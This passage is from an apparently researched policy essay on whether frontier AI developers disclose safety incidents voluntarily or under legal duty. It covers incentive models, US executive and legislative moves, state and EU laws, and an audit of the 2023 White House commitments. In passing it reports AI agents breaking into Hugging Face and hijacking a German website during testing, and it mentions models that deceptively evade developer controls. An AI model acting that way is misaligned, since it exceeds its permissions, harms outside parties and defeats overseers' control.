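| Receiver passes on half of its reports | $2m | 10% | $50m | $5m | No |
| Receiver passes on a tenth | $2m | 2% | $50m | $1m | Yes |
| The same, plus a 3% risk from states and private plaintiffs | $2m | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | No |
| Receiver passes on a tenth, but the incident is far more serious | $5m | 2% | $500m | $10m | No |

In the third case, federal officials have kept their promise, but a state attorney general or a private plaintiff may still get the report. A federal statute could protect the company more widely than an agency's promise, if Congress worded it that way. One bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would create an exemption for sharing information in good faith solely to prevent, investigate or mitigate an AI security risk, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It covers sharing through CAISI and the Frontier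 Model Forum.

The last case is more worrying for supporters of the view. As incidents become more serious, a developer's loss from reporting them will often grow faster than the help and credit it receives. A level of protection that brings in many reports about small flaws may therefore bring in none about the worst ones, and the overseer could mistake the steady flow of small reports for candour.

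A company can also apply the condition to each part of a report. It might describe a flaw accurately to get help with it, but leave out that a manager had known about it for a month. So with too little protection, a company may submit an incomplete report or none at all.

The chance p should count only the extra risk that reporting creates, which is small if the enforcer would have found out anyway. The condition also leaves out the consequences for a company that stays silent and gets caught, which supporters of a legal duty want to make severe.

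### How the June order took shape

The negotiations over Trump's order show how much some in the industry feared that a voluntary review would become mandatory. Officials began work on the order after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Under the resulting draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

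Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Others in the industry wanted the 90 days cut to 14. A source also told Axios there was a question about whether a company sharing a model with the US government could still share it with allied countries for their own safety tests. The answer would have mattered to UK AISI, which depends on the same companies for early access.

Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way, according to Lawfare. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that government review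 before release would slow them down in the race with China. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sacks also feared the voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Wiles revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that more powerful models were coming and that the White House could not put off a framework forever. Sacks joined a White House meeting by telephone on 1 June. Trump approved a 30-day version that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

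Accounts differ on how much else Sacks won. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause ruling out licences. But Lennett compared the texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) and found that the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. Sacks may have won those points earlier in the drafting. The clear change between the two versions was the cut in the period from 90 days to 30.

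In terms of the reporting condition, Sacks was worried that p could rise later. A developer that opens its models to the government today has to consider what a later administration might do with that access and information. The clause against licensing offers some reassurance, but a later president could replace the order. The White House text also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court. If an agency misused what a developer had handed over, the developer would need to rely on a contract or another law.

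Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but warned that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved partners, according to The Next Web (2026).

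The controls followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive to Bessent. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the tests influenced the decision. So there is no good evidence that the government punished Anthropic for anything it disclosed to CAISI. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which formally made the decision. A developer could reasonably conclude that showing a model to a body with no powers had brought the model very close to a body that could block it.

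### Whether outsiders can tell

The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell how frank a company is being, because selective disclosure is so hard to detect. A supporter of this view could therefore keep believing that developers were candid no matter what they withheld.

Supporters can reply that useful findings and repeated access are indirect signs of frankness. For example, CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI repaired them. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their agreements with CAISI instead of leaving, and three more developers signed up. Companies would be less likely to continue giving access if they thought openness had hurt them.

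The number of vulnerabilities a body finds is an imperfect sign of how frank developers are with it, because it also depends on the body's resources. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Neither body can punish a developer, so enforcement power can't explain the difference. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which may explain much of it. UK AISI also works more closely with regulators in its own government, yet American developers have evidently still given it useful access.

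Repeated access is even weaker evidence of candour, since testing a model does not reveal past incidents. A company may also keep cooperating to please a government that buys its products or could restrict them. Anthropic gave testers documents on weaknesses it already knew about, which is better evidence because the testers might not have found those weaknesses themselves.

A stronger test would compare what a company told an overseer with what its own records contained at the time. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could allow this comparison if the court requires the company to produce its records of the 80 incidents.

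## The view that safety disclosure must be a legal duty

A court can order OpenAI to produce its incident records, but only after someone has sued. Supporters of a legal duty want the law to require developers to give the government this information from the start. They expect a company to withhold whatever would hurt it most as long as that is legal.

### Who wants a duty

OpenAI is the most prominent company to ask for a legal duty. On 9 September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He argued that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wants testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident-reporting rules for the most advanced systems, according to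 The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates", presumably tests that a model must pass before launch.

OpenAI had opposed similar duties two years earlier, when it lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto California's SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and incident reports (Salvaggio, 2026, *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*). Salvaggio acknowledges that the company may have objected more to a state making the rules than to the rules themselves. Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities.

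The new position has committed OpenAI to little so far. Lehane did not name a federal bill, and two of the four California bills he endorsed create few immediate duties. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent assessors but does not itself require developers to hire them, and the state has until 2029 to set up the register of auditors under AB 1405, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

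In Congress, the main sponsors of a federal duty to disclose are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte wants "transparency, independent evaluation, and timely reporting of serious safety incidents" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

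State legislators have also tried to make disclosure a legal duty. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who used to work at Google, proposed a bill to require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

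Campaigners tend to give companies less credit for volunteering bad news. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," and added that he would celebrate when they stopped putting his life at risk (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for mandatory incident reporting together with government power to halt the riskiest models.

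Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan in the White House, argues in his newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* that Trump's "voluntary" order of June 2026 became a licensing system in practice, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Supporters of a written law can use this complaint, because companies would be able to read the requirements in a statute.

### Whether silence gives a company away

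A law would be less necessary if companies with bad news revealed it by staying silent. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when this happens. If companies can report at no cost and cannot lie, and outsiders know they have something to report, outsiders will take silence as bad news. Companies with better news will then report it to avoid being mistaken for those with worse news.

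In a hypothetical example, five developers have safety scores out of 100. Outsiders know the scores but not which developer has which, so they rate every silent developer at the average of the silent group. If nobody reports, that average is 50, so Developer A, with a score of 90, does better by reporting. The average of the other four is then 40, so Developer B reports its score of 70. The same reasoning then applies to the next-highest scorer, and so on.

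| Developer | Score | Average of this developer and those below it | Reports if reporting is free? | Reports if it costs 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | Yes | Yes, and keeps 75 |
| B | 70 | 40 | Yes | Yes, and keeps 55 |
| C | 50 | 30 | Yes | Yes, and keeps 35 |
| D | 30 | 20 | Yes | No, since it would keep only 15 |
| E | 10 | 10 | Makes no difference | No |

If reporting is no burden, only E stays silent, and everyone can work out that its score is 10. If reporting is a burden equivalent to losing 15 points, D and E both stay silent and outsiders rate each at 20, which is too low for D and too high for E.

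Disclosure can reveal an AI developer's trade secrets, show attackers a weakness or give a plaintiff evidence. These risks usually burden the developer more than writing the report does. They are greatest for serious incidents, so a developer's silence is least informative about the incidents the public has most reason to want reported.

The reasoning also fails if outsiders do not know whether a company has the information, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there are two developers at each of the five scores, and only one in each pair has tested its model. The five untested developers have nothing to report. If the tested developers with scores of 30 and 10 also stay silent, the average score of the seven silent developers is about 41. Both gain by staying silent because outsiders cannot tell them from the untested developers, while the tested developer with a score of 50 still does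 better by reporting.

Dye's point applies especially to AI incidents. According to The Business Times, Reuters reported in September 2026 that rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Until then, outsiders could not hold OpenAI's silence against it, because they did not know there was anything to report. When a company launches a major model, however, most outsiders assume that the company has tested it, so they can notice if it publishes no results.

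Even a company that publishes everything may get little credit if readers cannot interpret the results. Developers choose many of their own tests, so customers can't easily tell whether one company's good result means more than another's. A safer developer therefore has less to gain from reporting. Expert bodies such as UK AISI can interpret the results better, but they often receive them in confidence. CAISI may know that a developer has not sent its latest model, but customers and legislators cannot draw any conclusion from this unless CAISI discloses it.

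A law can fix some of this without forcing a company to reveal a bad result. The final versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave outside audits optional but require developers to disclose whether they used them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That removes the doubt Dye identified, at least for audits, and lets customers ask a developer why it had none.

### What a penalty for silence adds

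In the reporting condition, B > p × L, the help and credit have to outweigh the expected loss. A legal duty adds a cost to staying silent:

B + q × F > p × L

q is the chance that someone discovers the developer's silence, and F is the penalty for it. In the first invented case, B was $2 million and p × L was $5 million, so the developer kept quiet. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. Even if discovery were certain, one such fine would raise B + q × F only to $3 million, and the developer would still keep quiet.

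A daily penalty can make reporting the better choice for a developer. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day in the June 2026 discussion draft that preceded their current bill. A developer that stayed silent for 60 days would risk a fine of up to $60 million, and would do better to report if it thought the chance of discovery was above 5%.

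A company caught hiding an incident may lose customers or face a lawsuit in addition to paying a fine. Even so, a legal duty with a small fixed fine probably influences mostly companies that were already close to reporting.

Lawmakers can also make concealed incidents more likely to come to light by protecting employees who report them. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff in risk roles who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or federal authorities. This protection may matter more than the fine, because employees are often the only people outside management who know that an incident happened.

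### What the law already requires

Frontier developers already have legal duties to disclose, mostly to California and the European Union. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, explains the main ones. California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

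The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. Illinois' SB 315, approved in 2026, goes further than either by requiring outside audits, as CSIS notes.

The EU AI Act applies to companies that deploy their models in the EU, and its safety duties start at a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators for new frontier models unless a model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

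The deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely:

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
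| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the EU Code, a company must also explain the root cause of an incident, send updates at least every four weeks until it is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

None of these rules requires a developer to give a model to CAISI or UK AISI, or to notify the Super Intelligence Force. They also omit many incidents. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from loss of control, catastrophic risks that materialise, stolen weights that lead to death or injury, and models that deceptively get round their developer's controls. It probably would not cover the Anthropic model that submitted visa forms, which hurt nobody and does not seem to have deceived anyone.

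### The FRONTIER bill and its rivals

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including a loss of control that caused no harm. The largest developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The June order, by contrast, disclaims the power to stop a release. However, the bill as introduced would not let the Commerce Department subpoena a company's records, so officials would still struggle to verify what they received.

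The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the sponsors have since disagreed over how it should treat state laws. Their original text would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers, which would displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on and that she may go ahead without him.

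Unless Congress passes the bill before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee. But with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A federal duty therefore still depends on Trump, who has ruled out federal AI regulation, or on enough Republicans willing to overrule him.

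Other proposals range from voluntary reporting to a pause in development. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, has sponsored a bill to help people report AI flaws voluntarily. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, including loss of control over agents and the failure of critical safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

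### Minimal reports and premature formats

Opponents worry that a duty to report would lead companies to write only what the law demands and have lawyers remove early guesses. SB 53 may also make companies' frameworks less specific, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises a particular test before every launch therefore takes on more risk than one that promises "appropriate" testing.

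Legislators also have to define incidents and set thresholds while the technology is changing. A threshold based on computing power could miss a dangerous model that someone trained cheaply. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December panel that states could adopt conflicting definitions, and that the cost of following them all would fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point about small businesses applies less to frontier disclosure laws, whose heaviest duties fall on a handful of very large companies.

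Some supporters of a duty agree that fixing a format is risky. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, warns against "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place". It favours the FRONTIER bill because the bill sets the single goal of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk and licenses competing organisations to check whether developers meet it. These verifiers could improve their methods without a new law, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that did poor work. However, if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, and the government might find out only after something has gone wrong.

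Supporters of a legal duty reply to the worry about minimal reports that the overseer can learn of an incident from even a dry, lawyerly notice, and can then ask questions about it. This reply works well for serious, clearly defined events but much less well for near misses, where the useful part of a report is often an engineer's tentative explanation.

A government could require reports of serious events and leave other reports voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about voluntary reports triggering a duty would remain, but legislators could reduce it by barring officials from using a good-faith voluntary report as evidence that a developer missed a deadline.

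## The view that voluntary disclosure lasts only with a threat or reward behind it

A third view is that an overseer can do without enforcement powers if developers face an outside threat or reward, such as a legislature ready to pass a disclosure law or a benefit reserved for companies that disclose. Supporters expect developers to cooperate for as long as disclosure serves their interests better than silence. They can accept that engineers talk more freely to a body that cannot punish them. CAISI could be that body, while Congress threatened to legislate.

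### The threat of a binding rule

Economists worked out the argument for pollution control. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled companies and regulators that agree on voluntary measures to head off legislation. In its simplest form, the idea is that a company joins a voluntary scheme if

C ≤ r × M

Here C is the cost of taking part, r is the chance that a binding rule will follow if the company stays out, and M is the cost of obeying that rule.

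Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining a disclosure scheme would cost a developer $12 million a year, counting staff time, delayed launches and the risk of leaks. A disclosure law would cost it $60 million a year, because it would have less say over timing and format. If the developer sees a 30% chance of the law, staying out has an expected cost of $18 million, so it joins. Then an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation, and the chance falls to 15%. Staying out now has an expected cost of $9 million, so the developer leaves, although its models may be as dangerous as before. The break-even chance is 20%, which is the cost of joining divided by the cost of the law.

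A reward, R, can keep the developer in the scheme when the threat is weaker:

C ≤ r × M + R

| Chance of a binding rule | Expected cost of staying out | Joins without a reward? | Joins with a $4m reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18m | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | $12m | Yes, just | Yes |
| 15% | $9m | No | Yes |
| 10% | $6m | No | No |
| 0% | $0 | No | No |

The $4 million reward lowers the break-even chance to about 13%. With no threat, the reward would have to cover the full $12 million.

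Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, used a fuller version of the condition that also counts extra sales of a safer product, the goodwill a company earns by volunteering, and the damages it expects to pay if something goes wrong. If a binding rule is certain to follow a refusal, a company in her model always volunteers, even without a reward, because volunteering costs no more than obeying the rule and may earn goodwill. Without a threat or a reward, it volunteers only if extra sales and lower expected damages cover the cost. Extra sales are unlikely when buyers cannot judge a product's safety even after using it, which is often true of AI models.

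The threat also affects how much a company agrees to do. In an earlier paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that a regulator and a single company can always reach an agreement that benefits both, but that the company generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. So if the chance of legislation falls to 15%, the developer in the example might bargain the scheme down to one that costs $9 million instead of leaving. It could keep publishing system cards but stop reporting incidents, and a count of the scheme's members would not show the change.

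### When the threat hangs over a whole industry

A disclosure law passed by Congress would apply to all frontier developers, not just the one that refused to cooperate, which weakens the threat to each. If a developer puts the chance of a law at 30% without its participation and 25% with it, joining reduces the chance by only 5 percentage points, so r in the condition is 5%. Each developer can also hope that its rivals will disclose enough to keep Congress satisfied.

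Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two identical firms that each earn $100 when they pollute freely. The government wants to cut their total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax both if they miss the target. If they share the cut equally, each earns $96. If one makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other still earns $100. If neither acts, the tax leaves each with $64. One firm therefore makes the whole cut, since $84 is better than $64, and the other has no reason to give up $4 to help.

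The government still meets its target in this example because one firm's cut makes up for the other's pollution. In a disclosure scheme, though, even if one developer reports all its incidents in detail, officials still learn nothing about those a rival has hidden. A demanding scheme is also harder to sustain. When Dawson and Segerson tightened the target to 12 units, a firm that made the whole cut did no better than under the tax, so it was possible that neither would act.

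The threat of regulation may not work on a company that wants to be regulated. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national regulation. If it expects a federal law to replace several state laws, it might save money under that law and would then have no reason to prevent it by disclosing voluntarily.

### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite used game theory and studies of regulation around the world to argue for combining persuasion with sanctions. They are best known for the "enforcement pyramid". According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), an official starts by explaining the purpose of a rule, moves up to warning letters or civil penalties, and finally uses criminal penalties or takes away a licence. Officials move up only when persuasion fails, and they ease off when the company cooperates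 again. Most cases should end at the bottom of the pyramid because the company knows what could come next.

Braithwaite argued in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators are better able to "speak softly when they carry big sticks". He also considered a range of smaller sanctions crucial. An official whose only penalty is to close a company down is very unlikely to use it over a late report, and the company knows this.

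In the United States, federal officials overseeing frontier AI have few options between persuasion by CAISI and export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026. If a developer sends CAISI a thin report, officials cannot start with a small fine. A penalty also encourages disclosure only if companies believe that disclosing makes the penalty less likely, and the June controls were not a response to a refusal to disclose.

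CAISI also cannot impose penalties itself, so it would have to tell another agency when a developer stopped cooperating. Developers might then be as guarded with CAISI as they are with an enforcer. CAISI could reduce this problem by telling other agencies whether a developer had taken part but not what it had disclosed. However, a developer could still satisfy CAISI by taking part but disclosing very little.

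### Proposals that reward developers for joining

The most detailed proposal for AI, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), offers developers protection from some lawsuits. A government commission would license several private oversight bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit each developer once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for injury or loss) over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

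Ball leaves each private body to decide what developers must disclose. He says governance should encourage tasks such as publishing information about a model's risks and test results, giving models to the government for national security testing before release, and sharing data on how people use them. In practice, a developer would have to show its auditor enough to prove that it met the standards, which could include internal test results and incident logs.

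Developers might all choose the most lenient body, so Ball would let the commission revoke a body's licence for negligence. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give a careful developer reason to avoid a body known to be lenient. But the commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that covered most of the industry, since that would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

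Ball's plan would let large developers decline to take part and risk being sued, whereas the FRONTIER bill would make audits compulsory for them.

A second proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry writes and enforces its own rules under government supervision. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton, a former chair of that commission, may permit AI companies to set up a similar organisation for safety and security standards. If it followed FINRA's example, members would open their records to its investigators and report certain rule breaches themselves.

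FINRA can fine or expel its members, and most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law. AI developers could leave an organisation that Clayton had merely permitted. The main reward for membership would be a say in the rules, which would be valuable mainly if the companies expected the government to write stricter ones otherwise.

Procurement preference, in which the government favours suppliers that disclose, is so far more an expectation than a worked-out proposal. The June 2026 order is voluntary, but taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026). Those companies would disclose by giving early access to covered models. An agency could ask for more in its contracts, such as notice of any incident involving a model it uses.

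Procurement can reward disclosure without a new regulator, but it would have most influence on developers that want government work. It could also lead a company to hide a bad result from an agency it hopes to sell to. And if agencies refuse to buy from developers that don't take part, the reward becomes close to a penalty.

### Empty threats

Critics object that companies stop believing a threat that nobody carries out. If a developer thinks the government is equally likely to be serious or bluffing, and that a serious government would answer a refusal to disclose with a binding rule 60% of the time while a bluffing one never would, it puts the chance of a rule at 30%. If a rival then stops disclosing and the government does nothing, the developer lowers the chance that the government is serious to about 29%, and the chance of a rule to 17%. After a second refusal goes unanswered, the chance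 of a rule is about 8%.

With the costs in the earlier example, the developer leaves after the first unanswered refusal. If it receives the $4 million reward, it stays until the second.

Supporters can reply that this happens only when companies call the government's bluff. If every developer discloses, the government has no reason to act, so a year without action is not evidence that it was bluffing. Segerson accepted that officials must be prepared to impose standards if a voluntary approach fails. A legislature could make that threat more believable by passing a disclosure law in advance and suspending it while developers disclose enough, though it would still need the votes to pass the law.

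Companies can also weaken the threat by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of legislation as the result of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In that model, a voluntary agreement still leaves society better off and is more efficient than the pollution quota the legislature might have imposed. However, the model compares pollution controls. Legislators may have trouble judging whether voluntary disclosure is good enough, because the companies hold the information legislators would need.

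### Rewards for saying little

A reward can benefit the companies that disclose the least. Suppose full disclosure costs a developer $12 million, a vague report costs $3 million, and either one earns a $4 million reward. Without a threat, a developer loses $8 million by disclosing fully and gains $1 million by filing the vague report. Adding a threat does not help if the government also accepts the vague report.

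Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, expects companies to game regulatory rewards and considers punishment more useful. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, point out that an industry may clean up on its own to prevent a tax but has no reason to prevent a subsidy. If officials say they will pay for disclosure, developers may hold back information they would otherwise have shared for free.

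The usual answer is to reward things an outsider can check, such as whether a developer handed over a model before launch or gave an auditor access to its incident logs. Rewarding developers for reporting few incidents would be a mistake, because the easiest way to earn the reward would be to stop reporting them.

### Giving up lawsuits

In Segerson's model, a company may adopt safety measures partly to reduce the damages it expects to pay. A developer protected from lawsuits over misuse loses that reason to be careful. If the protection ends cases early, victims may never get the company records that would show the developer had been reckless.

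Ball limits the protection in response to such worries. It would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and attacks someone. The protection would therefore probably not have covered OpenAI for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing.

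He also doubts that tort suits are much of a check. Most end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely establish what happened, and only about half the money awarded reaches victims. Lawmakers could preserve more of that check by protecting developers only below a certain level of harm. Ball's example is $500 million in property damage. Above that level, a court could presume the developer had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. Weaker protection is a smaller reward, however, and Ball expects fewer developers would join if it were weakened across the board.

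### If the government rules out regulation

When a government rules out regulation, developers have little reason to expect a binding rule. On this view, they would then disclose only what benefits their business. They would keep making disclosures that take little effort and help with sales or security, such as answering questionnaires and letting testers look for bugs. They would cut back first on disclosures that could delay a launch or expose them to lawsuits. Developers with large government contracts would keep disclosing more than the rest.

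Lyon and Maxwell argued that American agencies often turned to voluntary environmental programmes because they could not get a law passed. In 1993 industry lobbying defeated President Clinton's proposed energy tax, and his climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary schemes. Companies joined for modest benefits such as technical advice and software. On this reasoning, a voluntary AI scheme may be a sign that the threat of legislation has already failed, though it can still be better than no scheme at all.

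Federal AI regulation remains possible even though Trump has ruled it out. His task force is considering mandatory reporting, and his term ends in January 2029, so a developer planning several years ahead has to allow for a president who disagrees with him. California, New York and the EU already have disclosure laws and could extend them. On this view, voluntary disclosure would therefore fall more sharply if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with a federal disclosure requirement.

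If this view is right, developers should disclose more when a disclosure bill gains support and less after it fails. A developer that kept reporting its worst incidents after the threat had gone, with no contract or legal protection to gain, would be evidence against it.

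## Have AI developers disclosed what they promised?

Developers made two large sets of safety promises, at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul summit in 2024, with no penalty for breaking them. Outsiders have since checked what the companies published, but have had much less success finding out what the companies shared privately.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments range from testing models for dangerous abilities to labelling AI-generated images, and two deal directly with disclosure. In the second commitment, companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In the sixth, they promised to report publicly on their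 models' abilities, limitations and safety test results. The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept these commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The disagreement was high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to the wording of the commitments. It is unclear, for example, what a company has to do to "protect children".

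The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores are weak evidence that signing changed companies' behaviour.

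On information sharing, the average was also 53%, but this figure flatters the companies:

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing safety standards and practices | 16 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

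All 16 companies earned the first point by belonging to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Without that point, the average falls to about 38%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the government point, for their August 2024 agreements with the institute. Wang and colleagues could not see what the companies had shared under those agreements, so the point reflects only that a channel for sharing existed, not how much the companies used it.

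The 14 companies without the government point have not necessarily broken a promise. The companies agreed to publish evidence of what they had done only in the sixth commitment. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with a weaker model could argue that the commitments did not apply to it. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average was either 17% or 23%, as the abstract and the results section differ, apparently because Palantir gets no points in one calculation and full marks in the other. But a company that protects its weights well has good reason not to explain how.

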